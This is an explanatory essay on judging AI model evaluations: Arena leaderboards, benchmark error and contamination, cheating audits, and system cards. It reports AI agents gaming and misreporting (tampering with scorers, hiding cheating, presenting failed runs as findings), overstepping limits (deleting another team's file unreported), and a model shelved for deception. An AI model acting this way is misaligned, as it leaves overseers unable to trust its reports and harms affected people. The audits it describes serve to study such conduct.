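The study describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. Arena objects that this figure doesn't measure performance on Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a machine, with no human votes. That is a fair objection to the figure itself. ArenaHard rankings do track Arena's closely, with a correlation of 98.6%, but that correlation comes from comparing different models and might not hold for a model trained on this kind of prompt. Taken at face value, the improvement would equal about 200 rating points, far more than anyone gets from picking the best of 50. A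 leading developer would surely gain less, though it is unknown how much less, because its models have already had a great deal of training on conversations.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 a Meta model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental took second place on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the same Maverick that Meta had released to the public. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed the difference, because the public version didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the public version to the site and tightened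 its rules.

The high score came from an experimental version of Maverick, but Meta released a different version to the public. Voters did like the experimental version, so more votes would have confirmed its score. People could catch the mismatch because Meta had released Maverick's weights, which let anyone run the public version and compare. With a closed model, users could have relied only on the model's style and their own tests.

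### What voters reward

Maverick also shows how much an answer's style can affect votes. The online glossary *chatbot arena* reports that researchers have found that longer answers win a disproportionate share of battles. Arena can correct for such effects by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula. If longer answers win more often than the models' ratings would predict, the term accounts for the average effect of length, and the ratings reflect what remains. The size of the correction depends on the type of task. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes on web-search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it returned the search leaderboard to the formula without the extra term while it investigated.

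Such corrections can remove too much or too little. A longer answer is sometimes better because it covers more, and the correction then penalises a real strength. Flattery and unearned confidence are much harder to measure than the number of words or headings, so a correction may miss them.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are "to typical users on typical queries", not performance in long, consequential work. This seems about right when voters don't know the answer, but it is too harsh when they can see the result. On Arena's web-development leaderboard, for example, voters can check whether a page's menu works. Arena has also split its votes by subject, and since November 2025 it has ranked models separately on the 5.5% of prompts it classes as expert-level. People who write expert prompts are more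 likely to notice wrong answers, so for a claim about legal or medical work, that ranking is better evidence than the overall one, though it rests on far fewer votes.

Arena's defenders can fairly reply that being liked is worth measuring. The Decoder reports that the company called it "a positive thing" if private testing helps models to suit millions of people's preferences. This is a good reason to use the leaderboard when choosing a chatbot, but the rankings don't help much in assessing a claim that a model can keep accounts unaided.

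### Who pays for it

Arena sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Arena's paid service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue and that every major lab used the leaderboard. According to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), annualised revenue was $30 million in January. Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January and $3.1 billion in October.

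TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* puts the conflict of interest in its headline. Arena has a commercial reason to keep large developers happy, and generous private testing is one way to do that. It also has a reason to stay honest, because a ranking that buyers distrust would be worth little to the developers near the top. There is no public evidence that paying customers get higher ratings, but outsiders can only partly check. Arena has published its ranking code and some of its votes, so anyone can rerun the calculation on those votes, but outsiders can't see the private tests.

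### Arena in late 2026

Since the dispute, Arena has changed a lot about how it calculates and labels scores, but less about private testing. The table compares the main requests in *The Leaderboard Illusion* with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| What Singh and colleagues asked for | Arena's rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested, with no withdrawals | Developers get the results for unreleased models privately and may withdraw a model during testing. Once testing of a public model begins, Arena won't stop it. |
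| Set a fixed limit on private variants | Developers may test several variants, as capacity allows. The rules give no number. |
| Make retirements clear and visible | Arena keeps a public list of retired models but reserves broad discretion over which to retire. |
| Show models in battles more evenly | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments. Arena reweights the votes to offset any imbalance. |

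In September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" label to address the role of luck when a score is the best of many. A model that Arena tested anonymously before release keeps the label after release until it has received enough new votes. In its reply to the study, Arena had proposed a threshold of 2,000 new votes, and only for models with more than ten variants tested in parallel. The rule it adopted covers every model tested before release but has no stated vote threshold.

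To prevent a repeat of the Maverick case, Arena requires a developer that wants a score on the day of an early release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will sell. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can test the public version. This makes a false claim riskier, but the confirmation is still the developer's word. Arena also still gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models, which it says is meant to help them improve. Developers that test the most can therefore still gain the advantage that the training experiment pointed to.

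Other rules have also changed within the year, so a screenshot of a ranking is of little use without its date. Arena's policy of 30 April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. The later version does not mention this option. In July 2026, Arena also recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5, a closed model, on four leaderboards, using only votes from 1 July onwards.

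Arena's votes now come from a wider range of situations. Since March 2026 Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and since May it has counted the votes from them. These battles tend to involve longer and harder prompts, with more coding. Their votes also brought two new biases, as voters favoured the answer on the left and favoured a model from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena now corrects for both with extra terms in the formula.

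Agent Arena, a newer leaderboard that opened in June 2026, ranks models on longer jobs by what users and agents do instead of by votes. Its signals include whether users download the files, express disapproval or ask for another try. These are closer to measuring whether the work was useful, but each depends on a definition that can be flawed. Arena's first measure of how well models take correction counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that made none earned nothing. Arena replaced the measure on 30 September. Download counts can also mislead, because a user may well download a spreadsheet without noticing that its totals are wrong.

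## Benchmark scores

A benchmark score records how much of a fixed set of tasks a model got right, so an answer's style usually counts for less than it does in Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. Anyone who has the tasks and the marking rule can in principle repeat the test. But two careful testers can publish different scores for the same model, and a high score can come from memorized answers or from cheating.

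### From tasks to a percentage

To produce a score, a tester chooses the tasks, and a harness passes each one to the model with instructions and sometimes tools. The model makes one or more attempts at each task. A program, a person or another model marks the attempts, and the tester averages the marks.

The choice of tasks limits what a benchmark score can show. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of digital work: the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could fully take over a digital profession.

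Grading programs can also make mistakes, and can repeat the same one thousands of times. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, used an open-source evaluation harness from the research group EleutherAI to grade answers to MATH, a benchmark with a test set of 5,000 competition problems. When they gave the harness the benchmark's own reference solutions, it marked only about 70% of them correct, so a model that answered every problem correctly could have lost about 30 points. They worked with the harness's developers to fix the fault, and warn that scores from the affected routine before 23 August 2025 may be wrong.

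The same work can get a high score or a very low one, depending on how the tester combines the marks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 met a larger share of the rubric on AA-Briefcase than any other model, yet met every item on only 3% of tasks. This can happen because small failures add up. If each task had 20 items and a model met each item 84% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 20 on about 3% of tasks.

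Every score also has a margin of error. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* tasks, and the tasks are like a random draw from some wider kind of work, then:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. A score of 60% on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which gives a margin of about 7 points. The model's pass rate on this kind of work in general could therefore plausibly be from 53% to 67%.

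The gap between two models' scores is even less certain. The software company MindStudio reports scores of about 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 55.8% for Fable 5.1 on Terminal Bench 4.0, a test of long jobs on a computer's command line. If each model were tested on its own random set of tasks, each set would need about 4,300 tasks for this 2.1-point gap to exceed its 95% margin of error.

Testers normally give two models the same tasks, which reduces the margin of error because only the tasks on which the models disagree affect the gap between their scores. Suppose one model passes 120 of 200 tasks and another passes 110, with 20 tasks that only the first passes and 10 that only the second passes. The gap is 5 points, with a margin of error of about 5.3, compared with 9.7 if the models had been given separate sets of tasks. Readers can calculate the smaller margin only if the tester publishes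 results for each task.

### One model, two scores

A model's benchmark score can depend on how much computing it uses. In December 2024, ARC Prize, which runs the visual-puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, published two scores for a preview of OpenAI's o3. The model scored 75.7% with six sampled solutions per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples and about 172 times as much computing. The model and the puzzles were the same, so apart from luck, the 12-point difference came from the extra samples and computing. Both scores are correct, but a reader who sees only the higher one won't know how much computing it took.

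The harness can have a similar effect. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in which a model acts over many steps. MindStudio explains that the model ran with an adapter that kept its reasoning from one step to the next. This setup is fair if the product people buy also keeps the model's reasoning between steps. But the chart compared Astra's score with those of older models run under less favourable conditions, so the adapter may explain some of the gap. Fable 5's two GPQA scores differed because of Anthropic's filter, which is also outside the model.

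A new version of a benchmark can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) found that comparisons of the two models were reporting a 66–61 win for Fable 5.1 on an independent index. Those figures came from an outdated version of the index, and on the current version the models tied at 53. The marketing-data company Improvado reports the same tie and identifies the index as the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a testing firm.

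A benchmark score is easier to interpret when the tester also reports the time budget. For OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Sol had more time, so a bigger time budget can't explain Astra's higher score.

### Questions the model has already seen

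Contamination raises a model's score without raising its ability, and outsiders can rarely search a closed model's training data for test material. To measure the effect, Schaeffer and colleagues trained small models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, on ordinary web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, including its solutions.

With up to about ten copies of the problems in their training text, the models scored close to the baseline, which was nearly zero. With around 100 copies, which made up roughly 2% of the largest model's training text, they scored close to the maximum. When the team reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed the numbers but kept the wording, every model fell back to the baseline, and none scored above 0.04%. The models had memorised the solutions and learned no mathematics they could apply to other problems.

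The temperature testers choose, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, also affects the scores of contaminated models. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models. It cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong word can throw a model off a solution it is reciting. Long solutions were harder to recite than short ones.

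The study doesn't show how much contamination adds to the score of a frontier model in 2026. Larger models gained more from a given number of copies, which suggests that the problem is bigger for frontier models. However, training on more fresh text weakened the effect, and developers train frontier models on enormous amounts of it. The small models also had no real skill at mathematics, so memory accounted for their whole score. A strong model might solve most of the problems without having seen them and gain only a few points from contamination.

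Schaeffer and colleagues also found that contamination affects a model well before it affects the score. After training on a single copy of the test, almost all the models predicted the text of the official solutions better than the team estimated they would have after unlimited training on clean text. Detecting this requires the probability the model gives each word, which most users of a closed model can't get. But anyone can reword the questions or change their numbers. If the new version is no harder, a large drop in the score is good evidence of memorisation.

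### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. It has 500 problems from open-source projects. In each one, the model changes the project's code to fix a reported bug, and the change must pass tests that the model can't see. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after paying programmers to remove unfair problems from an earlier version.

In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. For example, a test may look for a function by the name the original programmer chose, even though the problem never mentions that name.

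These faults shift the score in opposite directions, but they don't cancel out. A test that rejects good solutions will still accept the original programmer's fix, because the test was written to go with it. A model that has memorized that fix therefore passes where a model that works out an equally good one fails. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could mean that the model has memorized more of the fixes.

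Careful reviewers can find faults in other benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch had recently reviewed eight benchmarks. Epoch verified one and judged three to be flawed, but had too little published information to reach a verdict on the other four.

### Passing without doing the task

An agent can also pass a test by cheating, which AI researchers often call reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security firm launched in December 2026, measures how often this happens on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the firm counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared store. It would have passed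 a grader that checked only the free space, even though it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

The rates vary widely. The figures for Anthropic's models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and the others come from Gray Swan's own page.

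| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Subtracting these percentages from a model's scores on other benchmarks would not correct for cheating, because how often an agent cheats depends on how easy it is to cheat and how hard it is to solve the task honestly, which both vary between tests. To find out how much cheating inflates a particular score, someone has to read the transcripts from that test.

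*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit in which the security company Dreadnode checked AI models for cheating. Dreadnode gave 23 cybersecurity tasks to 22 models under three sets of instructions and examined all 1,518 transcripts. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were not real solutions. Cheating raised some models' scores as much as fivefold. Earlier audits had found far less cheating, including one by the US standards agency NIST that found it in 0.3% of the logs from a similar benchmark.

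Dreadnode then told the models not to cheat. With the strictest warning, which listed forbidden behaviour and said that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still produced passes by cheating, and a warning led four models to cheat more. Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated can't replace reading the transcript. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models the AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most wouldn't admit it.

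### When every model scores near the top

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. The usual remedy is a harder benchmark, which takes time and money to build. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) looks for another remedy in the transcripts, since two models can both get a task right while one goes straight to the solution and the other makes mistakes first.

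The study simulated saturation using old results in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The researchers grouped models by half-year of release and called a task saturated if the three strongest models from one half-year had all solved it. For each model from the next half-year, they kept only the transcripts of saturated tasks it had solved, so that they could not infer anything from the number of right answers. From these transcripts, they tried to predict the model's ability on the harder tasks they had set aside. They measured that ability with item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each test-taker's skill and each question's difficulty.

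The paper compares four ways of predicting a model's ability with a simple baseline, for 16 models released in late 2025 and early 2026. The error is the average squared difference between predicted and measured ability, so lower is better.

| Method | How it works | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Gives every new model the average ability of the older ones | 1.37 |
| Text embeddings | Turns each transcript into a list of numbers that represents its content | 1.01 |
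| Single scoring | An AI judge gives each transcript a score | 1.01 |
| Text features | Measures such things as length and writing style | 0.86 |
| Pairwise judging | An AI judge compares two models' transcripts | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging did best in all four fields, and its advantage over the baseline was statistically clear in coding and cybersecurity. But the baseline is easy to beat, because models usually improve from one half-year to the next. A forecaster who assumed only the usual improvement would probably have done better than 1.37.

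An outsider's assessment depends heavily on which parts of a transcript the developer shows. When the researchers hid the models' reasoning, the error of pairwise judging rose three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science. Developers of closed models often withhold that reasoning. The method still beat the baseline for all six closed models the researchers tried it on, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but only in coding.

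The method can also fail badly when a good estimate is most valuable. In early 2025 developers released the first large group of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When the researchers predicted these models' mathematical ability from older models, the error was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for ordinary models of the same period, and the judge rated every reasoning model too low. Removing the reasoning text from the transcripts only reduced the error to 3.37. A method based on older models may not detect skill in a new kind of model.

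### Tied on an index, 17 points apart at work

Analysts often combine many benchmarks into an index, such as Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, so that a fault in any one benchmark has less effect on the result. But the index's single number can hide large differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, but software engineering scores of 164 and 167. A firm that used the overall score to choose a model for its programmers would have picked the one that scored lower on software engineering.

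Epoch tests AI models on its own office work. In the October round, described by Hong and colleagues, six models tried 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research. Reviewers marked each result against the standards Epoch applies to its staff, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

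By November, Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index, and GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with it, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The newer versions' scores had diverged on the office tasks, where Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. In research work, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

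Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, which probably explains part of the difference. In the October round, the models did better on clearly defined jobs such as coding than on jobs that required judgement. Two models that are equally good at clearly defined jobs can still differ widely on jobs that require judgement.

However, Fable's 17-point lead comes from only a few tasks. If there were 11 tasks again and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% margin of error on the average gap would be about 13 points, and the lead would be clear. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin would be about 20 points, and the lead could be luck. Epoch also dropped a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so the averages leave out some work the models can already do.

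Another new set of tasks put the models in the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks they made with 14 specialist partners, even though they rated it poor at software engineering. They chose the benchmark's 11 fields, which include chip design, law and biology, because they expect expensive models to be most useful there. This result and Epoch's can both be right, because a research group's office work and chip design need different skills. Neither test can show which model is better in general, so a buyer should look for the test closest to their own work.

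### Can anyone compare closed models?

Some researchers think most such comparisons rest on too little information. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) accept that a closed model can show something is possible, or produce solutions that people can check. But they argue that evaluating or comparing closed models is sound "only in principle", because developers don't currently provide what this would require. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are sufficient for both purposes.

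Their objection has three parts:

- **Versions.** A developer can change the system behind a name without notice. It can also retire an old version, after which nobody can repeat a study of it.
- **Credit.** Users deal with a whole system, which may include a hidden system prompt, filters, web search and several models. They can't tell how much of a result is due to the language model itself.
- **Missing information.** A closed system returns only text. A doctor might want to know how probable the model considers its second diagnosis, but a percentage that it writes in its answer need not match the probability it computes internally.

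The sceptics support their first point with a test of whether numbers are prime, on which results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023. The test is weaker evidence than it seems because every number in it was prime, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in 2023. A model that switched from usually guessing "prime" to usually guessing "not prime" would seem to have lost an ability it never had. The models' behaviour did change, as the sceptics say, but a test that included non-prime numbers would have shown that they were no worse at identifying primes.

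Testers can address much of the objection about versions through good test design. They can run two closed models on the same tasks during the same week, alternate between them, and repeat a few tasks at the end to check whether either model has changed. The comparison then holds for those systems on those dates. A scientist studying language models in general would want more, but this is enough for someone deciding what to buy that month.

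The credit problem matters only for some claims. If the claim is that Fable 5.2 can handle a firm's accounts, the filters and the hidden prompt are part of what the firm is paying for. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge that if developers solved the version problem, researchers could compare closed models as complete products, though they couldn't say why one did better. The credit problem is much more serious for a claim that a new training method improved the model's reasoning, since a new search tool or a longer system prompt might have produced the same scores.

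Private and newly written tasks also separate closed models clearly. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, and the models it tested had cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%. An unannounced update or a different system prompt could perhaps account for a few points, but hardly for a gap that large. A two-point lead on a public benchmark could come from either of these, or from test items in the training data. Even private items aren't completely secret, because they have to pass through the developer's servers.

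An open model can memorise a test, cheat on it or be marked by a faulty grader just as a closed one can, so downloadable weights wouldn't solve most of the problems in this section. They would, however, let people repeat a test years later. With a closed model, the closest substitute is for the tester to publish every transcript. Other people can then mark the old answers again after the developer has retired the model, though they can't ask it anything new.

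## System cards and launch claims

Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, outsiders could test it only with the company's permission. Most of what the public knows about the model's behaviour before that date comes from Anthropic's system card and the launch posts that pick out the highlights. Anthropic wants high scores in a launch table, but a low score is more convenient on a test of whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, because a high one may mean extra safeguards or a later release.

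### Reading the Fable 5.2 card

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card chapter by chapter. The card briefly describes training, then covers the tests that Anthropic ties to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Later chapters cover cybersecurity, safeguards, the safety of agents, and alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. METR and the AI Security Institute did some of the testing.

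In one biology exercise, teams used Mythos 5.2 on research problems, and graders marked their reports. One problem involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another involved rare earths. Anthropic presumably chose Mythos because its biology safeguards are looser than Fable's, and refusals would hide the model's capabilities. The results therefore don't describe what a Fable subscriber would get.

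The baseline is weaker because it rests on guesses about what would have happened without the model. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants on each problem, 13 on one and 14 on the other said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos. METR's 2025 trial showed that such guesses can be far off, even when they come from people who know the work well.

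No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" by the model, such as overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work. The teams had trouble with the software around the model, which may partly explain the low scores.

Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that readers need to know what higher number would have counted as reaching it. Without that number, a reader can see that scores are rising from one model to the next but can't tell how close the latest model is to the threshold.

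Cards also change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, and two days later the company corrected figures in three sections that were labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". It also corrected Fable 5's best effort level on one benchmark from "max" to "high". OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after release. The revision explains which alignment tests OpenAI built after training, and adds that not observing failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Anyone who quotes a card should note the date of the version they read.

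### What nobody else can test

The card includes information that only Anthropic could have supplied, such as reports of cheating during training, behaviour during a pilot inside the company, and findings from reading the model's internal state. Outsiders testing the finished product later could not observe the first two.

The developer is also the only source on models it hasn't released. In December 2026 Anthropic published charts of its models' progress since 2023. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the charts include three internal models, from August, September and November, and that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's capability index. Without the charts, the public would not have known that Anthropic had a Claude model so far ahead of the one on sale. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding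 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world can't see what is going on inside AI labs.

### When silence is bad news

Developers choose what to publish, but under some conditions this freedom doesn't benefit them. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed this independently in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*.

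Suppose many developers have each run a test that gives a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Each developer can publish its score or stay silent, but it can't publish a false one. Each wants readers to think as highly of its model as possible.

1. If nobody published, readers would assume that each model scored the average, 50. Every developer with more than 50 would gain by publishing.
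2. Once those developers publish, the silent ones all have scores between 0 and 50. Readers now assume 25, so every developer with more than 25 gains by publishing.
3. The assumed score for silence then falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and after seven rounds it is below 1.

Eventually every developer with a score above zero publishes it, and readers correctly assume that any developer that stays silent has the lowest possible score. Economists call this unravelling. It requires that readers can verify published scores and know that every developer has a score.

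Readers of a system card rarely know the second of these things. Ronald Dye worked out what follows in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If some developers never ran the test, a developer with a bad score can stay silent and pass for one of them. Let *q* be the probability that a developer has a score, and *t* the lowest score that it would publish. The silent group then consists of developers without a score, who would have averaged 50, and developers hiding a score below *t*, who average *t*/2. A developer that scored exactly *t* gains nothing either way, so *t* must equal the average of the whole silent group:

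t = [(1 − q) × 50 + q × (t/100) × (t/2)] / [(1 − q) + q × (t/100)]

The solution is:

t = 100 × √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

| Chance that a developer has a score | Lowest score it publishes | Share of silent developers that are hiding one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 75% | 33 | 50% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

If 100 developers each have a 75% chance of having run a test, about 25 will have no score to report. Suppose another 25 ran the test, scored below 33 and withheld the result. Readers can't tell these two groups apart, so they credit all 50 developers with a score of 33. That is too low for the developers that never ran the test, which would have averaged 50, and too high for those that withheld their scores, which averaged 17.

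A missing result matters most when the developer almost certainly has it. If a company reports a famous benchmark for three models in a row and drops it for the fourth, readers have reason to suspect a poor score. But a company can drop an internal test that outsiders have never heard of without raising suspicion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. It also points to AI developers that report danger tests only for models with safeguards already on. Those results understate how dangerous a model would be if users found a way round the safeguards.

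### Claims that nobody can check

Much of a launch post can't be verified. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed unverifiable claims in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose again that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that a developer wants readers to believe its model is 10 points better than it is. Readers know this, so they can't take a precise claim of 73 at face value. A developer whose model was worth 63 would make the same claim.

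A vaguer message can still carry some information. Suppose developers choose between "ordinary", which readers take to mean 0 to 30, and "excellent", which they take to mean 30 to 100. Readers will then assume a model is worth 15 if it is called "ordinary" and 65 if it is called "excellent". A developer whose model is worth exactly 30 would like readers to believe 40, and either word would leave readers 25 points away from that. Developers with worse models prefer "ordinary", and those with better ones prefer "excellent", so the words keep their meanings. If developers want to exaggerate by 25 points or more, readers learn nothing even from vague messages.

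A developer launching a model probably wants to make the best impression it can, whether or not that impression is accurate. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as the smartest and best-aligned model in the world, but it would probably have wanted to say this even if it were false, so the description gives readers almost no information. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems. This claim is specific enough that someone else could show it to be wrong.

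One sentence in Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 combines a claim that outsiders can check with one they can't. The company reports that the models solved two open problems in black hole physics, which physicists can check once they have the solutions. It also reports that the models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Outsiders can't check that, and even the engineers would find it hard to prove. Other claims may become checkable later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* reports that a model trained by Mythos 5 outperformed one published in the journal *Science*, despite being 100 times smaller. The company promised to publish the results in the coming months. That promise makes a false claim riskier, but readers have to rely on Anthropic's word until the results appear.

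### Admissions against interest

A statement that hurts the speaker is usually better evidence, because few people would make it if it were false. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

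Suppose a reader initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model had serious alignment faults. Suppose also that OpenAI would shelve a model with such faults 40% of the time and a sound one only 2% of the time. The decision to shelve the model then has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises the probability of serious faults from 20% to 83%. The launch slogan discussed earlier hardly changed the probability. The 2% covers other reasons for shelving a model, such as disappointing performance or a better model nearly ready, and a reader who thinks those reasons are common should use a higher figure. The episode also makes OpenAI's later releases a little more informative, since it shows that the company sometimes holds a model back.

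Elon Musk made a plainer admission in November, when he said that the then-unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5 (International Business Times UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*). The remark deserves weight because Musk owns a large part of the business that makes Grok and had presumably seen its test results. But he also predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. That prediction is ordinary promotion, and he may even have admitted Grok 4.8's weakness to make the prediction more believable.

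Alarming claims are harder to interpret, because a warning that a model is dangerous also advertises its power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, in which Anthropic states that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company's policy defines this as capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. The statement may worry a regulator but may well appeal to an investor. Companies also list risks in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so Anthropic had reason to include the statement even if the threshold was some way off.

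METR provided better evidence by investigating inside Anthropic, where it estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3. The central estimate is just below Anthropic's threshold of two for this kind of risk, so whether Anthropic should treat the threshold as crossed depends on how much uncertainty it should tolerate. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz also objects to Anthropic's decision in the Fable 5.2 card not to trigger it.

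Outsiders can also consider what a company gives up. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that in late November Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, citing concern about AI improving itself. Six weeks is a lot to give up in this industry, although outsiders can't tell whether the training would otherwise have started on time.

### Anthropic's table of itself and its rivals

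The Remote Labor Index row in Anthropic's launch table has four scores. The project counts below are a reconstruction from the percentages.

| Model | Score | Projects passed out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |
| Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |

Each of the four percentages corresponds to a whole number of projects out of 240. Four unrelated figures would all do so only about once in 300 cases, so each model probably attempted the full set. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by 20.5 points. The 95% margin of error would be about 8 points even if the two models had attempted separate sets of projects, so luck can't account for the lead. The other three models' scores are too close to rank.

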